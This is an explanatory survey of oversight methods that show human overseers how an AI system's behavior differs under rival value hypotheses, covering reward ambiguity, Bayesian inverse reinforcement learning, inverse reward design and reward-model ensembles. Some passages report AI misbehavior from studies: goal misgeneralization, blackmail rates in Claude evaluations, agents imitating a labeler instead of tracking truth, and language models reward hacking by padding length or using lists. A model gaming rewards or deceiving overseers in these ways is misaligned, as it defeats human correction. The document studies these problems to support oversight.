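# Showing Overseers How AI Behavior Differs Under Rival Value Hypotheses

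## The problem and the basic procedure

People teach an AI system what to pursue through examples, ratings, written rules or a numerical objective. This material usually fits several accounts of what they want. One family of oversight methods makes those accounts explicit, produces the behavior each would lead to, and shows the differences to a person who can say which behavior is wrong. Much of the groundwork comes from robotics and reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error to collect reward. More recent work applies similar ideas to large language models.

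These methods address a weakness in ordinary testing. If a system behaves well throughout its training, its overseers learn only that its values lead to acceptable actions in the situations that came up. Quite different values may lead to the same actions in those situations but different actions in untested ones.

### Terms and a running example

A *reward function* assigns a number to each outcome or action, and the system tries to make the total large. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, write it as R(s, a, s′), the reward for taking action a in situation s and arriving in situation s′. A *policy* is a rule for what the system does in each situation. Following a policy from a starting situation produces a *trajectory*, a sequence of situations and actions s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁ and so on. Its total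 reward is Σ γᵗR(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁), where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

A *value hypothesis* is a candidate account of what an AI system should pursue. It can be a reward function, a trained model or a statement in words. The *overseer* is the person who judges the system's behavior and can have it corrected. *Value misspecification* is a gap between the values the system has been given or has learned and the values its overseer intends. A *distinguishing situation* is one in which at least two value hypotheses lead to different behavior. A *contrast* is a set of two or more behaviors that start from the same situation, each following a different value hypothesis.

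Suppose a robot carries parcels through office buildings, and the evidence so far leaves three hypotheses about what people want from it. Under each hypothesis, every route has a penalty, and the reward is the negative of that penalty (the example ignores γ). Under H1, which has probability 0.5, the penalty is the number of minutes the route takes. Under H2, which has probability 0.3, it is the number of minutes plus 4 for every private room the robot crosses. Under H3, which has probability 0.2, it is the number of minutes plus 50 times the expected number of collisions.

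The robot has trained in building A, where the same route has the lowest cost under all three hypotheses. Good deliveries there, however many, leave the probabilities at 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, because all three hypotheses predict them equally well. In buildings B and C, the lowest-cost route depends on the hypothesis. The table gives the cost of each route, with the lowest under each hypothesis in bold.

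| Building, route | Minutes | Private rooms | Expected collisions | Cost under H1 | Cost under H2 | Cost under H3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B, P | 6 | 2 | 0 | **6** | 6 + 4×2 = 14 | 6 + 50×0 = **6** |
| B, Q | 9 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 9 + 4×0 = **9** | 9 + 50×0 = 9 |
| C, P | 5 | 2 | 0.2 | **5** | 5 + 4×2 = 13 | 5 + 50×0.2 = 15 |
| C, Q | 8 | 0 | 0.2 | 8 | 8 + 4×0 = **8** | 8 + 50×0.2 = 18 |
| C, R | 11 | 1 | 0 | 11 | 11 + 4×1 = 15 | 11 + 50×0 = **11** |

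A robot that follows H1 takes P in both buildings. If people want H2, its route through B costs 14, when a route costing 9 was available. The difference of 5 is its *regret*, meaning how much worse a behavior is than the best available one, judged by the intended values. If people want H3, the same route through B has no regret, but P does have regret in C, where it costs 15 and R costs 11.

### Why good behavior in training proves little

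More data of the same sort would not help the robot's designers. Skalse and colleagues point out that several reward functions will often fit a data source equally well, even with unlimited data. Let f(R) be the data that a reward function R would generate, and g(R) whatever one wants to compute from R, such as a best policy. Under their condition, the ambiguity is harmless if every R′ that matches the intended reward on f also matches it on g. For the robot, f is its choice of route in building A, and g is its choice everywhere. All three hypotheses agree on f but disagree on g.

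Some ambiguity is only a matter of scale. For example, doubling every penalty under H1 doesn't change any route. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) distinguishes this rescaling from the case that matters here, in which two real rivals both explain everything the observer saw. Telling real rivals apart requires varied tasks. According to *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017), no single task can identify a hidden reward. But if each task adds a known reward of its own, two hidden rewards that lead to the same best behavior in every possible task can differ only by a constant.

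Such failures have occurred in experiments. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on a video game called CoinRun, with the coin always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent still ran competently to the end and generally ignored it. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. A replication in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that spreading the coin over the rightmost fifth of the level was enough.

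Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, call a level non-distinguishing when every best policy for the wrong goal is also a best policy for the right one, so that training there gives no signal against the wrong goal. In two of their three maze tasks, standard training kept producing the wrong goal until about 10% of levels were distinguishing. In the third, about 1% was enough. They assume a reliable reward in the distinguishing levels, which designers lack when the reward itself is in doubt, so somebody has to look at those levels and judge.

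It is also hard to guess which goal a system will pick up when training leaves the matter open. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to reach objects of particular shapes and colors, then tested them in mazes where they could choose between two objects. Training had not determined these choices, which covered 276 pairs of objects. Still, a single score per object predicted which of the two an agent would reach more often in about 90% of held-out pairs. Shape tended to count for more than color, and preferences from a first round of training persisted through a second. But an agent that Langosco and colleagues had trained to reach a yellow line favored color over shape. When offered a yellow gem and a red line, it took the gem 89% of the time. These preferences seem orderly enough to study, but a designer who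 used either experiment to predict the other would have guessed wrong.

These are small networks in toy worlds, but the AI company Anthropic has a comparable finding for language models. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which an assistant resists unethical temptations very similar to those in the test. The rate of misaligned behavior fell only from 22% to 15%. When the responses also included reasoning about the model's values and ethics, the rate fell to about 3%. Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose training included scenarios of this kind, had a blackmail rate near zero on the test. Its near-perfect score was weak evidence of how it would behave elsewhere, because it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training data.

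### The five steps

The robot's designers could wait until it reaches building C and somebody complains. The procedure brings the complaint forward.

1. Obtain candidate value hypotheses that all fit the evidence so far. For the robot these are H1, H2 and H3. The evidence can be of many kinds. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat demonstrations, comparisons, and even a person pushing the robot away or turning it off as choices that carry information about the reward, and a reward function that a designer wrote down can serve as evidence too, as in Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*.
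2. Find a distinguishing situation. Building A is useless for this purpose. B separates H2 from the other candidates, and C separates all three, which makes C the more revealing building.
3. Generate the behavior that follows from each hypothesis, normally in simulation, so that nobody gets hurt. In C the planner returns P for H1, Q for H2 and R for H3.
4. Show the behaviors to the overseer together, along with the consequences on which they differ. P takes 5 minutes, crosses two private rooms and carries a collision risk. Q avoids the rooms and keeps the risk. R takes 11 minutes and crosses one room with no risk.
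5. Update on the answer. Suppose the overseer always answers in line with the intended values. If the answer in building B is P, H2 drops out, and the remaining probabilities scale up to 0.5/0.7 ≈ 0.71 for H1 and 0.2/0.7 ≈ 0.29 for H3. In building C any choice of route leaves a single candidate. The designers then correct the robot, or go back for new candidates and another situation.

The update can only lead to a hypothesis on the candidate list. Suppose people care about both rooms and collisions, with the penalties given in H2 and H3. In building C, the total penalties are 23 for P, 18 for Q and 15 for R, so the overseer picks R and the update leads to H3, which ignores rooms. Building B would reveal the mistake, because P is the best plan there under H3, but the overseer would choose Q. The overseer should therefore see more than one contrast, even when the first separates every candidate.

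The closest published match to this loop is probably *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021). Its program takes a designer's reward function, infers what the designer might have meant, and proposes a new environment in which the current reward is likely to fail. The designer revises the reward, and the program updates its inferences and proposes another environment. This sped up the design process in tests on a simplified driving task, with both simulated designers and robotics experts. Revising a reward function is more work for a person than pointing at a bad route.

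### Approval, stated values and contrasts

The usual alternative is for an overseer to approve or reject one output at a time, seeing only what the system did in the situation it encountered. In building B, route P looks fine on its own because the parcel arrived in six minutes and nobody was hurt. To object, the overseer would have to think of Q unprompted.

Approval can also fail when every judgment is right. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, describe an agent that learns to label code as correct or incorrect from an engineer's labels, all of them accurate. The agent can get a perfect training score either by predicting whether the code is correct or by predicting what the engineer would say. These two policies give different labels on code with bugs too subtle for the engineer to catch. Friedl and colleagues prove that if a training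 method doesn't favor one agent over another when both do equally well in training, it may produce the agent that imitates the engineer.

That result also limits what contrasts can do. Showing an engineer the verdicts "correct" and "incorrect" side by side for the same piece of code doesn't help if the engineer can't find the bug. A contrast helps when overseers have never encountered the situation but would recognize the right behavior if they saw it.

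Asking the robot's overseer whether privacy matters does not settle which route to take in building B, because the answer will surely be yes, which is compatible with both. If each private room counts as x extra minutes, P totals 6 + 2x minutes and Q totals 9, so Q is better only when x is above 1.5. Unlike a general statement in favor of privacy, a choice between the two routes shows whether the overseer's x is above or below 1.5. People may also fail to foresee the situations in which their principles conflict. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of the trolley problem, in which a conductor can divert a train that is about to hit several people onto a track where it will harm one. A reward function that judges by outcomes and one that forbids certain acts agree in the common cases, where a track is empty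 or the current track holds fewer people, so ratings of the rare case are needed to tell them apart.

A further problem with language models is that a value's written description is a poor guide to what training on it will do. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) trained models on one value at a time and measured how their adherence to other values shifted, using value conflict scenarios, in which two values recommend different actions. Similarity between the written descriptions of two values barely predicted the shifts (a correlation of 0.05), while the best measures from the models' internal activations reached 0.45. The study did not test how well people can describe their own values, but it does mean that an overseer could agree with every word of a value statement and still need to see how a model trained on it behaves.

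### Learning what people want and testing a finished system

The same contrast can serve two purposes. In the procedure above, it lets the overseer's answers shape the robot when nobody yet knows which hypothesis is right. Researchers working on this problem include He and Dragan, and Reddy and colleagues.

A tester instead has to decide whether to accept a policy the robot already has. Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020), in *Value Alignment Verification*, compare this to a driver's test, with one short set of questions that a person can put to any robot. By their definition, a robot passes if its regret is at most some tolerance ε in every situation. They distinguish this task from reward learning because the tester needs only a yes or no, not the robot's exact reward function. Testing therefore takes fewer queries, at least under idealized assumptions. They prove that a constant number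 can be enough where active reward learning needs a number that grows logarithmically.

The right test depends on which values the tester intends. If the intended values are H2, building B is enough to catch a robot that follows H1 or H3, since both take P. If they are H1, a robot that follows H3 passes in B, so the tester needs building C. Testing language models can also reveal problems in the written rules that are supposed to govern them. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) gave twelve models scenarios that force a choice between two values, and used disagreement among the answers to find contradictions and gaps in those rules.

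## Drawing candidate values from a probability distribution

The parcel robot example gave the probabilities of its three value hypotheses. Bayesian inference is one way to obtain both the hypotheses and their probabilities. It starts from a *prior*, which gives each reward function a probability before any evidence is considered. It then multiplies each prior probability by the *likelihood*, which is how probable the evidence would be if people wanted that reward function. The products, rescaled to add up to 1, are the *posterior*. Designers can draw value hypotheses at random from the posterior, and the more probable ones will be drawn more often.

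### Learning from demonstrations

Much of this work builds on *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007). Inverse reinforcement learning infers an expert's reward function from the expert's behavior. In Ramachandran and Amir's example, the expert keeps choosing an action that leads at random to one of three states. A high reward in any of them would explain the choice, so Ramachandran and Amir infer a posterior distribution over reward functions instead of a single reward function.

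The likelihood requires a model of how people act. In the notation of Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the probability that the expert takes action a in situation s is

P(a | s, R) = exp(β Q\*(s, a)) / Σₐ′ exp(β Q\*(s, a′)),

where Q\*(s, a) is the total reward, according to R, of taking a and acting as well as possible afterward. The parameter β sets how reliable the expert is. At β = 0 the expert acts at random, and as β grows the expert almost always picks the best action. Ramachandran and Amir also assume that the expert is not exploring and follows the same policy throughout, which allows them to multiply the probabilities of separate actions together.

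Suppose a human courier takes route Q through building B, and β is 0.5. Under H1 and H3, Q costs 3 more than P, so the courier has a probability of 1/(1 + e^1.5) ≈ 0.18 of choosing it. Under H2, Q costs 5 less, and the probability is 1/(1 + e^−2.5) ≈ 0.92. Multiplying by the prior probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and rescaling so that the results sum to 1 gives 0.23 for H1, 0.68 for H2 and 0.09 for H3. If a second courier also takes Q, the probability of H2 rises to 0.92. The earlier updates, in which one answer eliminated a hypothesis, correspond to an infinite β.

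The prior matters most when there is little evidence. Ramachandran and Amir suggest a uniform prior for designers who know nothing about the reward, and a prior concentrated near zero when most situations have negligible reward. For planning tasks, they suggest a prior that favors high and low values over those in between, because a few goal states usually hold most of the reward.

If the robot only has to act, its designers can reduce the posterior to an average. Ramachandran and Amir prove that the best policy for the mean reward function also minimizes the expected loss over the whole posterior. But the average can't be used to contrast the hypotheses. With the original probabilities, the average costs in building C are 9.4 for P, 10 for Q and 12.2 for R. The robot would take P, and its plan would not show that a different route is best under hypotheses with half the total probability.

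### Treating a written reward function as evidence

Designers often write a reward function instead of demonstrating the task. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues apply the same reasoning to that case and call the approach inverse reward design. In their example, an engineer named Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly and avoid grass where it can. She writes a reward function that works well for grass and dirt paths, the terrain she has in mind. The robot then encounters lava, which she never considered. Her reward function doesn't penalize lava, so a robot that takes the function literally may drive into it.

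Alice's function is a *proxy reward*, the one a designer wrote down rather than the one she intended. The central assumption is that the better the behavior a proxy produces in the training environment, judged by the intended reward, the more likely a designer is to write that proxy. Alice tested her proxy where there was no lava. A reward function that penalizes lava would have produced the same behavior there, so her choice of proxy is not evidence against that function being the one she intended.

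To write this as a formula, describe each trajectory by a list of feature totals, such as steps on dirt, steps on grass and steps on lava. A reward function is then a list of weights w, one for each feature, and a trajectory's reward is the weighted sum. Let φ(v) be the average feature totals when the robot follows proxy v in the training environment. The posterior probability that the intended weights are w, given that the designer wrote v, is

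P(w | v) ∝ P(w) · exp(β w·φ(v)) / Z(w), with Z(w) = ∫ exp(β w·φ(u)) du.

The product w·φ(v) uses the intended weights to score the behavior that the proxy produced. β measures how good the designer is at writing reward functions. The normalizing term Z(w) sums the same exponential over every proxy u that the designer could have written, so the fraction compares the chosen proxy with its alternatives.

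The training environment contains no lava, so the lava total in φ is zero for every proxy. The lava weight therefore drops out of both the numerator and Z(w). If the prior treats the weights as independent, the posterior for the lava weight equals its prior, however high β is.

Suppose instead that the parcel robot's designers write down H1 as their proxy, and that H1, H2 and H3 are the only proxies they might have written. Tests in building A alone would again leave the probabilities unchanged. If they tested in building C, where each proxy leads to a different route, their choice is informative, and with β = 0.5 the probability of H1 rises to 0.90. Without the division by Z it would reach 0.99, because H1 never gives a route a higher penalty than H2 or H3 does. Dividing by Z prevents a hypothesis from gaining probability just because it gives every route a low penalty.

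Z also makes the method computationally demanding. Each proxy in the integral requires solving a separate planning problem, and the integral changes with w. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two approximations. The first replaces the integral with a sum over a random sample of proxies. The second integrates over trajectories, which amounts to running inverse reinforcement learning as if Alice had given β demonstrations of the proxy's behavior.

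In the tests, a robot using the posterior planned for the worst case among a set of sampled weights and largely avoided lava. It also handled a version with two sensors that agreed in training but disagreed about lava, where a robot that took the proxy reward literally could mistake lava for the target. The task was harder when the proxy depended on a terrain classifier, which sometimes labeled lava as the target. The tests used small simulated grids and no human designers. Worst-case planning also makes the robot avoid unfamiliar good things, such as a giant pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected follow-up questions to the designer to be the key to fixing wrong rewards.

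*Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan, 2018) tested the approach with people. Participants wrote a separate proxy reward function for each training environment, and the program multiplied the likelihoods to obtain one posterior. Across a grid world and a robot-arm task, this took 51.4% less time on average than writing a single reward function for all environments and led to 69.8% less regret in new environments. The advantage was largest when each environment contained only some of the relevant features. However, the participants were reproducing behavior that the experimenters had shown them, so they already knew what good behavior looked like. The robot also planned with the posterior's average, so the study supports the inference but provides little evidence about showing people the alternatives.

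### Drawing the samples

With three hypotheses, a computer can list the posterior probability of each. When reward functions have many continuous weights, it needs to sample from the posterior instead, usually by Markov chain Monte Carlo. The program starts from some reward function R and repeats the following steps.

1. It proposes a nearby reward function R′.
2. It computes the ratio of the posterior probability of R′ to that of R.
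3. It moves to R′ if the ratio is at least 1. Otherwise it moves with a probability equal to the ratio, or stays where it is.

After enough steps, the program visits each region in proportion to its posterior probability. Using the posterior after the first courier, a chain at H2 with H1 as the proposed next value would move there with probability 0.23/0.68 ≈ 0.33. Only the ratio matters, so the program doesn't need to add up the posterior over all reward functions. In inverse reward design, Z(w) does not cancel from the ratio, because it differs between R and R′. Ratner and colleagues therefore estimated it by averaging over randomly drawn proxies.

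Planning also adds computation, since each proposal changes the best policy and hence Q\*. Ramachandran and Amir's sampler, PolicyWalk, stores the current best policy and checks whether it is still best under R′. If it isn't, a few adjustment steps are usually enough. A later sampler, ValueWalk, proposes the values Q\* first and then works out the rewards they imply, which is generally much easier than planning, according to *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024). Both samplers are still in use, though on small problems. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports 100 warm-up steps followed by 200 to 1,000 more, depending on the environment, with every second sample kept. The program reran the chain from scratch whenever a new demonstration arrived.

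Particle filtering avoids the restart by keeping a fixed number of sampled reward functions, called particles, each with a weight. When an answer arrives, the program multiplies each particle's weight by the likelihood of that answer under that reward function. It occasionally copies high-weight particles and discards low-weight ones. This is quick enough for a live session with an overseer. Repeated copying leaves fewer distinct candidates, so programs usually shift the copies slightly to restore some variety.

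The number of samples can also affect behavior. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that worst-case planning was more robust when the planner chose the worst sample separately at each step. Each sample then had to contain the worst case for only one type of terrain, whereas a single sample chosen for a whole trajectory had to contain it for every type at once.

### Grouping samples by behavior

The designers turn a sample into behavior by giving the sampled reward function to a planner and running the resulting policy from the chosen starting situation. Bajgar and colleagues use the noisy policy given above because they want to predict what a human demonstrator would do. A contrast should show what the *robot* would do, so the best plan is more suitable. Noise could also make two trajectories differ even when they come from the same reward function.

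An overseer shouldn't see one trajectory per sample, because many different weights lead to the same policy. In the parcel example, let the penalties be x for each private room and y for each expected collision, instead of the fixed 4 and 50. In building C, the total to minimize is then 5 + 2x + 0.2y for P, 8 + 0.2y for Q and 11 + x for R. Suppose the samples are spread evenly over values of x from 0 to 10 and of y from 0 to 100. About 4% lead to P, 37% to Q and 59% to R, so a thousand samples reduce to three routes. Two samples picked at random would lead to the same route 49% of the time, leaving the overseer nothing to compare.

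The designers should therefore group samples whose plans match and show one trajectory from each group. The share of samples in a group estimates the probability that its route is best under the intended values. Exact matches are rare in larger environments, so the program can instead compare feature totals, such as minutes taken and rooms crossed, and treat plans with small differences as matching.

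Each grouping applies to only one situation. A sample with x = 1 and y = 50 and another with x = 5 and y = 90 both lead to R in building C, but in building B the first leads to P and the second to Q. If the program kept only one sample per group after building C, it could lose the disagreement about privacy. It should keep all the samples and regroup them for each new situation.

### How broad the posterior should be

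The evidence sometimes conflicts, as when a person says she wants avocado toast but keeps ordering cake. In *Combining reward information from multiple sources*, Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021) point out that multiplying likelihoods can go badly wrong in such cases. If each source is confident and at least one rests on a wrong assumption, every reward function fits at least one source very badly, and the rescaled result may be meaningless. They propose using a broader distribution instead, and list four properties it should have.

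- It should include every reward function that takes each weight from one source or the other, in case each source got different weights wrong.
- It should include the trade-offs that lie between the two sources.
- Where both sources lead to the same behavior, most of the distribution should lead to it as well.
- The behaviors that the two sources recommend should come up about equally often.

The second property matters particularly for contrasts. In the paper's example, an assistant is booking a flight for Alice, who can choose a nine-hour flight for $1, a five-hour flight for $2, a two-hour flight for $6 or a one-hour flight for $9. She said she wants the shortest flight, which the assistant encodes by valuing an hour of her time at $9. Her past choices favor cheap flights and imply a value of about 11 cents an hour. The $9 flight is best under the first reward function, and the $1 flight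 is best under the second. If an hour is worth $1 to her, the $2 flight is best, and if it is worth $2, the $6 flight is. An assistant that considered only the two original reward functions would never show her either of these middle options.

The properties can also conflict. In a simulated kitchen, flour can become pasta directly, or dough for cake or toast. One source gives 3 points for cake, the other gives 3 for toast, and both give 1 for pasta. If each source might have a wrong number, the intended reward could favor only pasta, so the robot should leave the flour alone. If the sources are right that cake or toast is better, the robot should make the dough.

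No method in the comparison fully has all four properties. The main proposal, Multitask Inverse Reward Design, simulates a mixture of the behaviors that the two sources recommend, then infers a reward function to explain the mixture. Its candidates never do worse, by the intended reward, than the worse of the two sources, but they can leave out intermediate trade-offs. A broader variant covers those trade-offs by also simulating reward functions that mix the sources' weights, but it keeps behaviors that both sources reject.

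The broader variant seems better for contrasts, because an overseer can quickly dismiss a bad candidate but cannot choose one that never appears. It has not been tested for this use, since Krasheninnikov and colleagues tested robots that had to keep their options open, not robots that asked questions.

### When the model of the human is wrong

Everything so far depends on an assumption about how people choose, and the posterior doesn't show when that assumption is false. Suppose the couriers in building B took Q because cleaners had blocked the corridor on P. The program has no data about the cleaners, so it counts each detour as a sign that people care about privacy. After five such trips, the probability of H2 is above 0.999. More data of this kind makes the error worse, because the formula treats each trip as an independent mistake when all five have the same cause.

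Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, asked how much errors in the human model can distort the inferred reward. They first showed that for any task with continuous actions, any set of demonstrations and any assumed model of the human, there is a real human whose behavior is as close as you like to the model in every situation, but for whom the inferred reward is badly wrong. The squared error exceeds half the largest squared distance between any two reward functions under consideration.

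The proof relies on a contrived human who picks a number between 0 and 1, where the unknown reward parameter θ sets whether low or high numbers are better. This person follows the model almost perfectly, but when θ is very close to 0, they wildly overvalue a tiny range around 1. If the only demonstration falls in that range, the program infers that θ is near 1, even though the range is so narrow that the overall difference between human and model is negligible.

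Their second result gives a condition that rules this out. Both the human's policy and the model must be strongly log-concave in the reward parameters, meaning that the logarithm of each action's probability curves downward as the parameters change. Roughly, an action that has become less likely as a parameter rises can't become more likely again as it rises further. The expected squared error in the reward is then at most 2/c times the average Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions) between the human's policy and the model, where c measures how strong the curvature is. Better models of people therefore give a tighter bound on the reward error.

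The condition can fail in ordinary cases. Hong and colleagues give a nine-cell grid in which moving up is best when θ is below 4 or above 6, but not in between. The bound can also be loose. For a person with mistaken beliefs about how the world works, the bound on the divergence includes a factor of 1/(1 − γ)², which is 2,500 at the γ of 0.98 used in the paper's grids.

The experiments are more encouraging than the bound. When simulated people overestimated their control or cared too little about the future, the error in the inferred reward grew gradually with the error in the assumed model of their behavior. The team also collected demonstrations from ten people playing a spacecraft-landing game. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before reaching the pad. The error in the inferred position of the pad shrank as the assumed model came closer to this behavior.

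These results concern a single best estimate, not a posterior, and Hong and colleagues assume the data identify the reward uniquely. Contrasts are meant for cases where that assumption fails. The findings are a good reason to improve models of human choice, but they don't show that a posterior will include the intended values when several reward functions fit equally well.

### Posteriors for language models

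The samplers above work with tens of weights, but a language model has billions. The *reward model* for a language model is usually another language model that learns to score responses from people's choices between pairs of them. If r(x, y) is its score for response y to prompt x, the probability that people prefer y to y′ is σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z). Ordinary training produces one score per response, with no estimate of its uncertainty.

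The Laplace approximation, a common shortcut, fits a bell curve around the trained weights. The curve is wide in directions where changing the weights barely affects the fit to the data. *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2024) applies it to a small set of added weights to correct overconfidence on unfamiliar inputs. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) applies it only to the last layer, with about 512 parameters, after normal training. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) instead uses a model that infers a posterior over rewards from a few demonstrations placed in its input.

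For a last layer with weights θ and a response with features z, the score is θ·z and its standard deviation is √(zᵀH⁻¹z). The matrix H summarizes the feature differences between the two responses in each training pair. The score is uncertain for responses that differ in ways the training pairs rarely did. Sampling θ from the distribution produces rival reward functions with little extra computation. Designers could find which response in a shared set each sampled function scores highest, and show the overseer where these top responses differ. Most published work uses the uncertainty for other purposes, such as penalizing uncertain scores during training or choosing which pairs people should label.

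How far that uncertainty can be trusted depends on the model's *calibration*. When a well-calibrated model gives responses a 70% chance of being preferred, people prefer them about 70% of the time. *RewardUQ* (2026) compares four methods, including a Bayesian last layer and several kinds of ensemble. Models trained on the UltraFeedback preference data and tested on a separate benchmark had an average calibration error below 0.1, and the error for their upper and lower bounds was below 0.01. The Bayesian last layer did best in most settings, but not all. Larger models brought diminishing returns, which *RewardUQ* attributes to their greater overconfidence.

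Those figures are decent, but they are averages over a standard benchmark, and neither shows how the models behave in the unusual situations that a good contrast needs. The bound error also counts only cases where the observed rate falls outside the bounds, so very wide bounds would score perfectly. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) points out that the standard method of labeling training data gives a 51% preference and a 99% preference the same label, which harms calibration. It recommends training on the stated confidence instead.

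*The Alignment Auditor* (Bou, Patel and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct evidence on unfamiliar inputs. It takes pairs of responses, one from a model trained to be less toxic and one from the original, and infers a posterior over the reward that would explain the difference. The variance of the inferred reward rose with distance from the training data, with a correlation of 0.989. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because when the score is a weighted sum of features, its variance grows with the size of those features almost by construction. The variance can flag an unusual input, but it doesn't show that the intended reward lies within the range of inferred rewards. The paper also uses a variational approximation, which fits a simple distribution to the posterior. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* reports that a variational method's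 uncertainty was unreliable for choosing queries, although in much smaller worlds.

A second finding by Bou and colleagues is more relevant to value misspecification. They updated the posterior in five rounds, each with new data, and then trained a language model on the average reward. With the reward from the first round, the model learned to avoid toxic words by producing repetitive or broken-off text. With rewards from later rounds, it wrote fluently and reduced toxicity about as much as a model trained on the original toxicity score. The first-round posterior was still wide, so quite different rewards fit the data, but this could not be seen from the average.

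Reward functions sampled from a last-layer posterior also share the same features, so they can't differ on anything those features leave out, however much data is added. In *RewardUQ*, methods with fixed features did markedly better when the underlying model had already been trained to score responses. When it was a general-purpose model, they did worse than methods that also adjusted the rest of the network.

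## Training several models that learn different values from the same data

Designers can train several whole networks, called an *ensemble*, on the same data and treat each as a value hypothesis, so that the candidates don't all rely on one network's features. In the simplest version, the networks differ only in their random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the training examples. Ensembles don't require anyone to write down a prior or a likelihood, so they are a common substitute for a posterior when the models are large. Designers assume that the data have settled any situation on which the members agree, so the situations worth showing to an overseer are those on which they disagree.

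Using disagreement to choose questions goes back to *query by committee*, which Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky published in 1992. A program trains several models on the labels it has, finds the unlabeled example they disagree on most, asks a person to label it, and trains the models again. If H1, H2 and H3 were the parcel robot's committee, the program would ask about building C, where all three disagree. Reddy and colleagues also use an ensemble's disagreement, but they generate new situations instead of choosing among existing ones.

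Training an ensemble of five large networks takes about five times as much computing as training one. *UMM-RM* (2025) reviews ways to reduce this for reward models. Members can share most of the network and differ only in their final layers, called *heads*, or in small sets of added weights called LoRA adapters. In a comparison that *UMM-RM* cites, adapters protected better than heads against *reward hacking*, in which a language model gets high scores by exploiting a reward model's errors. Other researchers average the weights of several reward models into one. That can make the scores more reliable on unfamiliar inputs, but it produces a single model, so an overseer has no differing scores to compare.

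### When every member makes the same mistake

Members of an ensemble usually share their training data and architecture, and often the pretrained model they started from. They may therefore share mistakes too. Suppose J reward models score on a common scale, each with an error variance of σ², and the average correlation between two models' errors is ρ. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, relate ρ to two quantities:

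- The error variance of the average score is σ²(1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J).
- The expected disagreement, meaning the average squared distance between a member's score and the mean score, is σ²(1 − ρ)(J − 1)/J.

With five models and σ² = 1, uncorrelated errors give an error variance of 0.2 and a disagreement of 0.8. If ρ is 0.9, the error variance is 0.92 and the disagreement is 0.08. In the second case, the ensemble is much less reliable but looks much more certain.

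No calculation on the scores alone can reveal a shared error. If every model scores a response 2 points too high, the scores are the same as if the response were 2 points better and the models were right. Similarly, if every member of the robot's committee ignores private rooms, all of them take P in building B, just as they would if people didn't mind.

J models with correlation ρ are equivalent to J/(1 + (J − 1)ρ) independent ones. In Afrin and Shihab's audit of real reward models, a panel of four was equivalent to about 1.5 independent models. That implies a correlation of about 0.56, at which even an unlimited number of models would be equivalent to only 1.8. The models may be somewhat more independent than this, because the audit measured errors against another learned model, and noise in that reference model can't be distinguished from an error shared by the whole panel.

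Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, measured how much reward models differ when trained with different random seeds. They pretrained five copies of the T5 language model from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the seed, and fine-tuned each copy five times for each task. The 25 reward models of a given size were almost equally accurate on data similar to their training data. But when picking the best of 16 responses, two models from different pretraining runs disagreed more than half the time, both on summaries and on an assistant's replies. Models from the same run were more alike and tended to overrate one another's top choices.

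Ensembles of reward models chose better summaries than a single reward model did. An evaluator preferred the summary chosen by a single reward model of the largest size to the original model's summary 85.3% of the time. This rose to 87.3% with five reward models from one pretraining run and to 90% with five from separate runs. But ensembles did not eliminate reward hacking. An assistant trained against an ensemble began to put about half of its answers in list form, compared with roughly 8% in the preference data. Summaries doubled in length, except when the training rewarded factual accuracy, which made them shorter and left them without numbers. Every reward model in the ensemble scored these changes as improvements.

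Those models had at most 3 billion parameters. More recent evidence suggests that better models share errors at least as much. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models are both wrong, they give the same answer more often if they are individually more accurate, or if they share a developer or base architecture. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine leading models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, and found that together they were worth about two independent votes.

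Choosing models from different families may not solve the problem. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), fifteen models estimated unknown quantities and tended to err in the same direction on the same items. Thirty estimates from different models were equivalent to 1.65 independent ones, and errors were not distinguishably more correlated within model families than across them. This differs from the 2025 result, perhaps because the models were small and the task was estimation instead of multiple choice.

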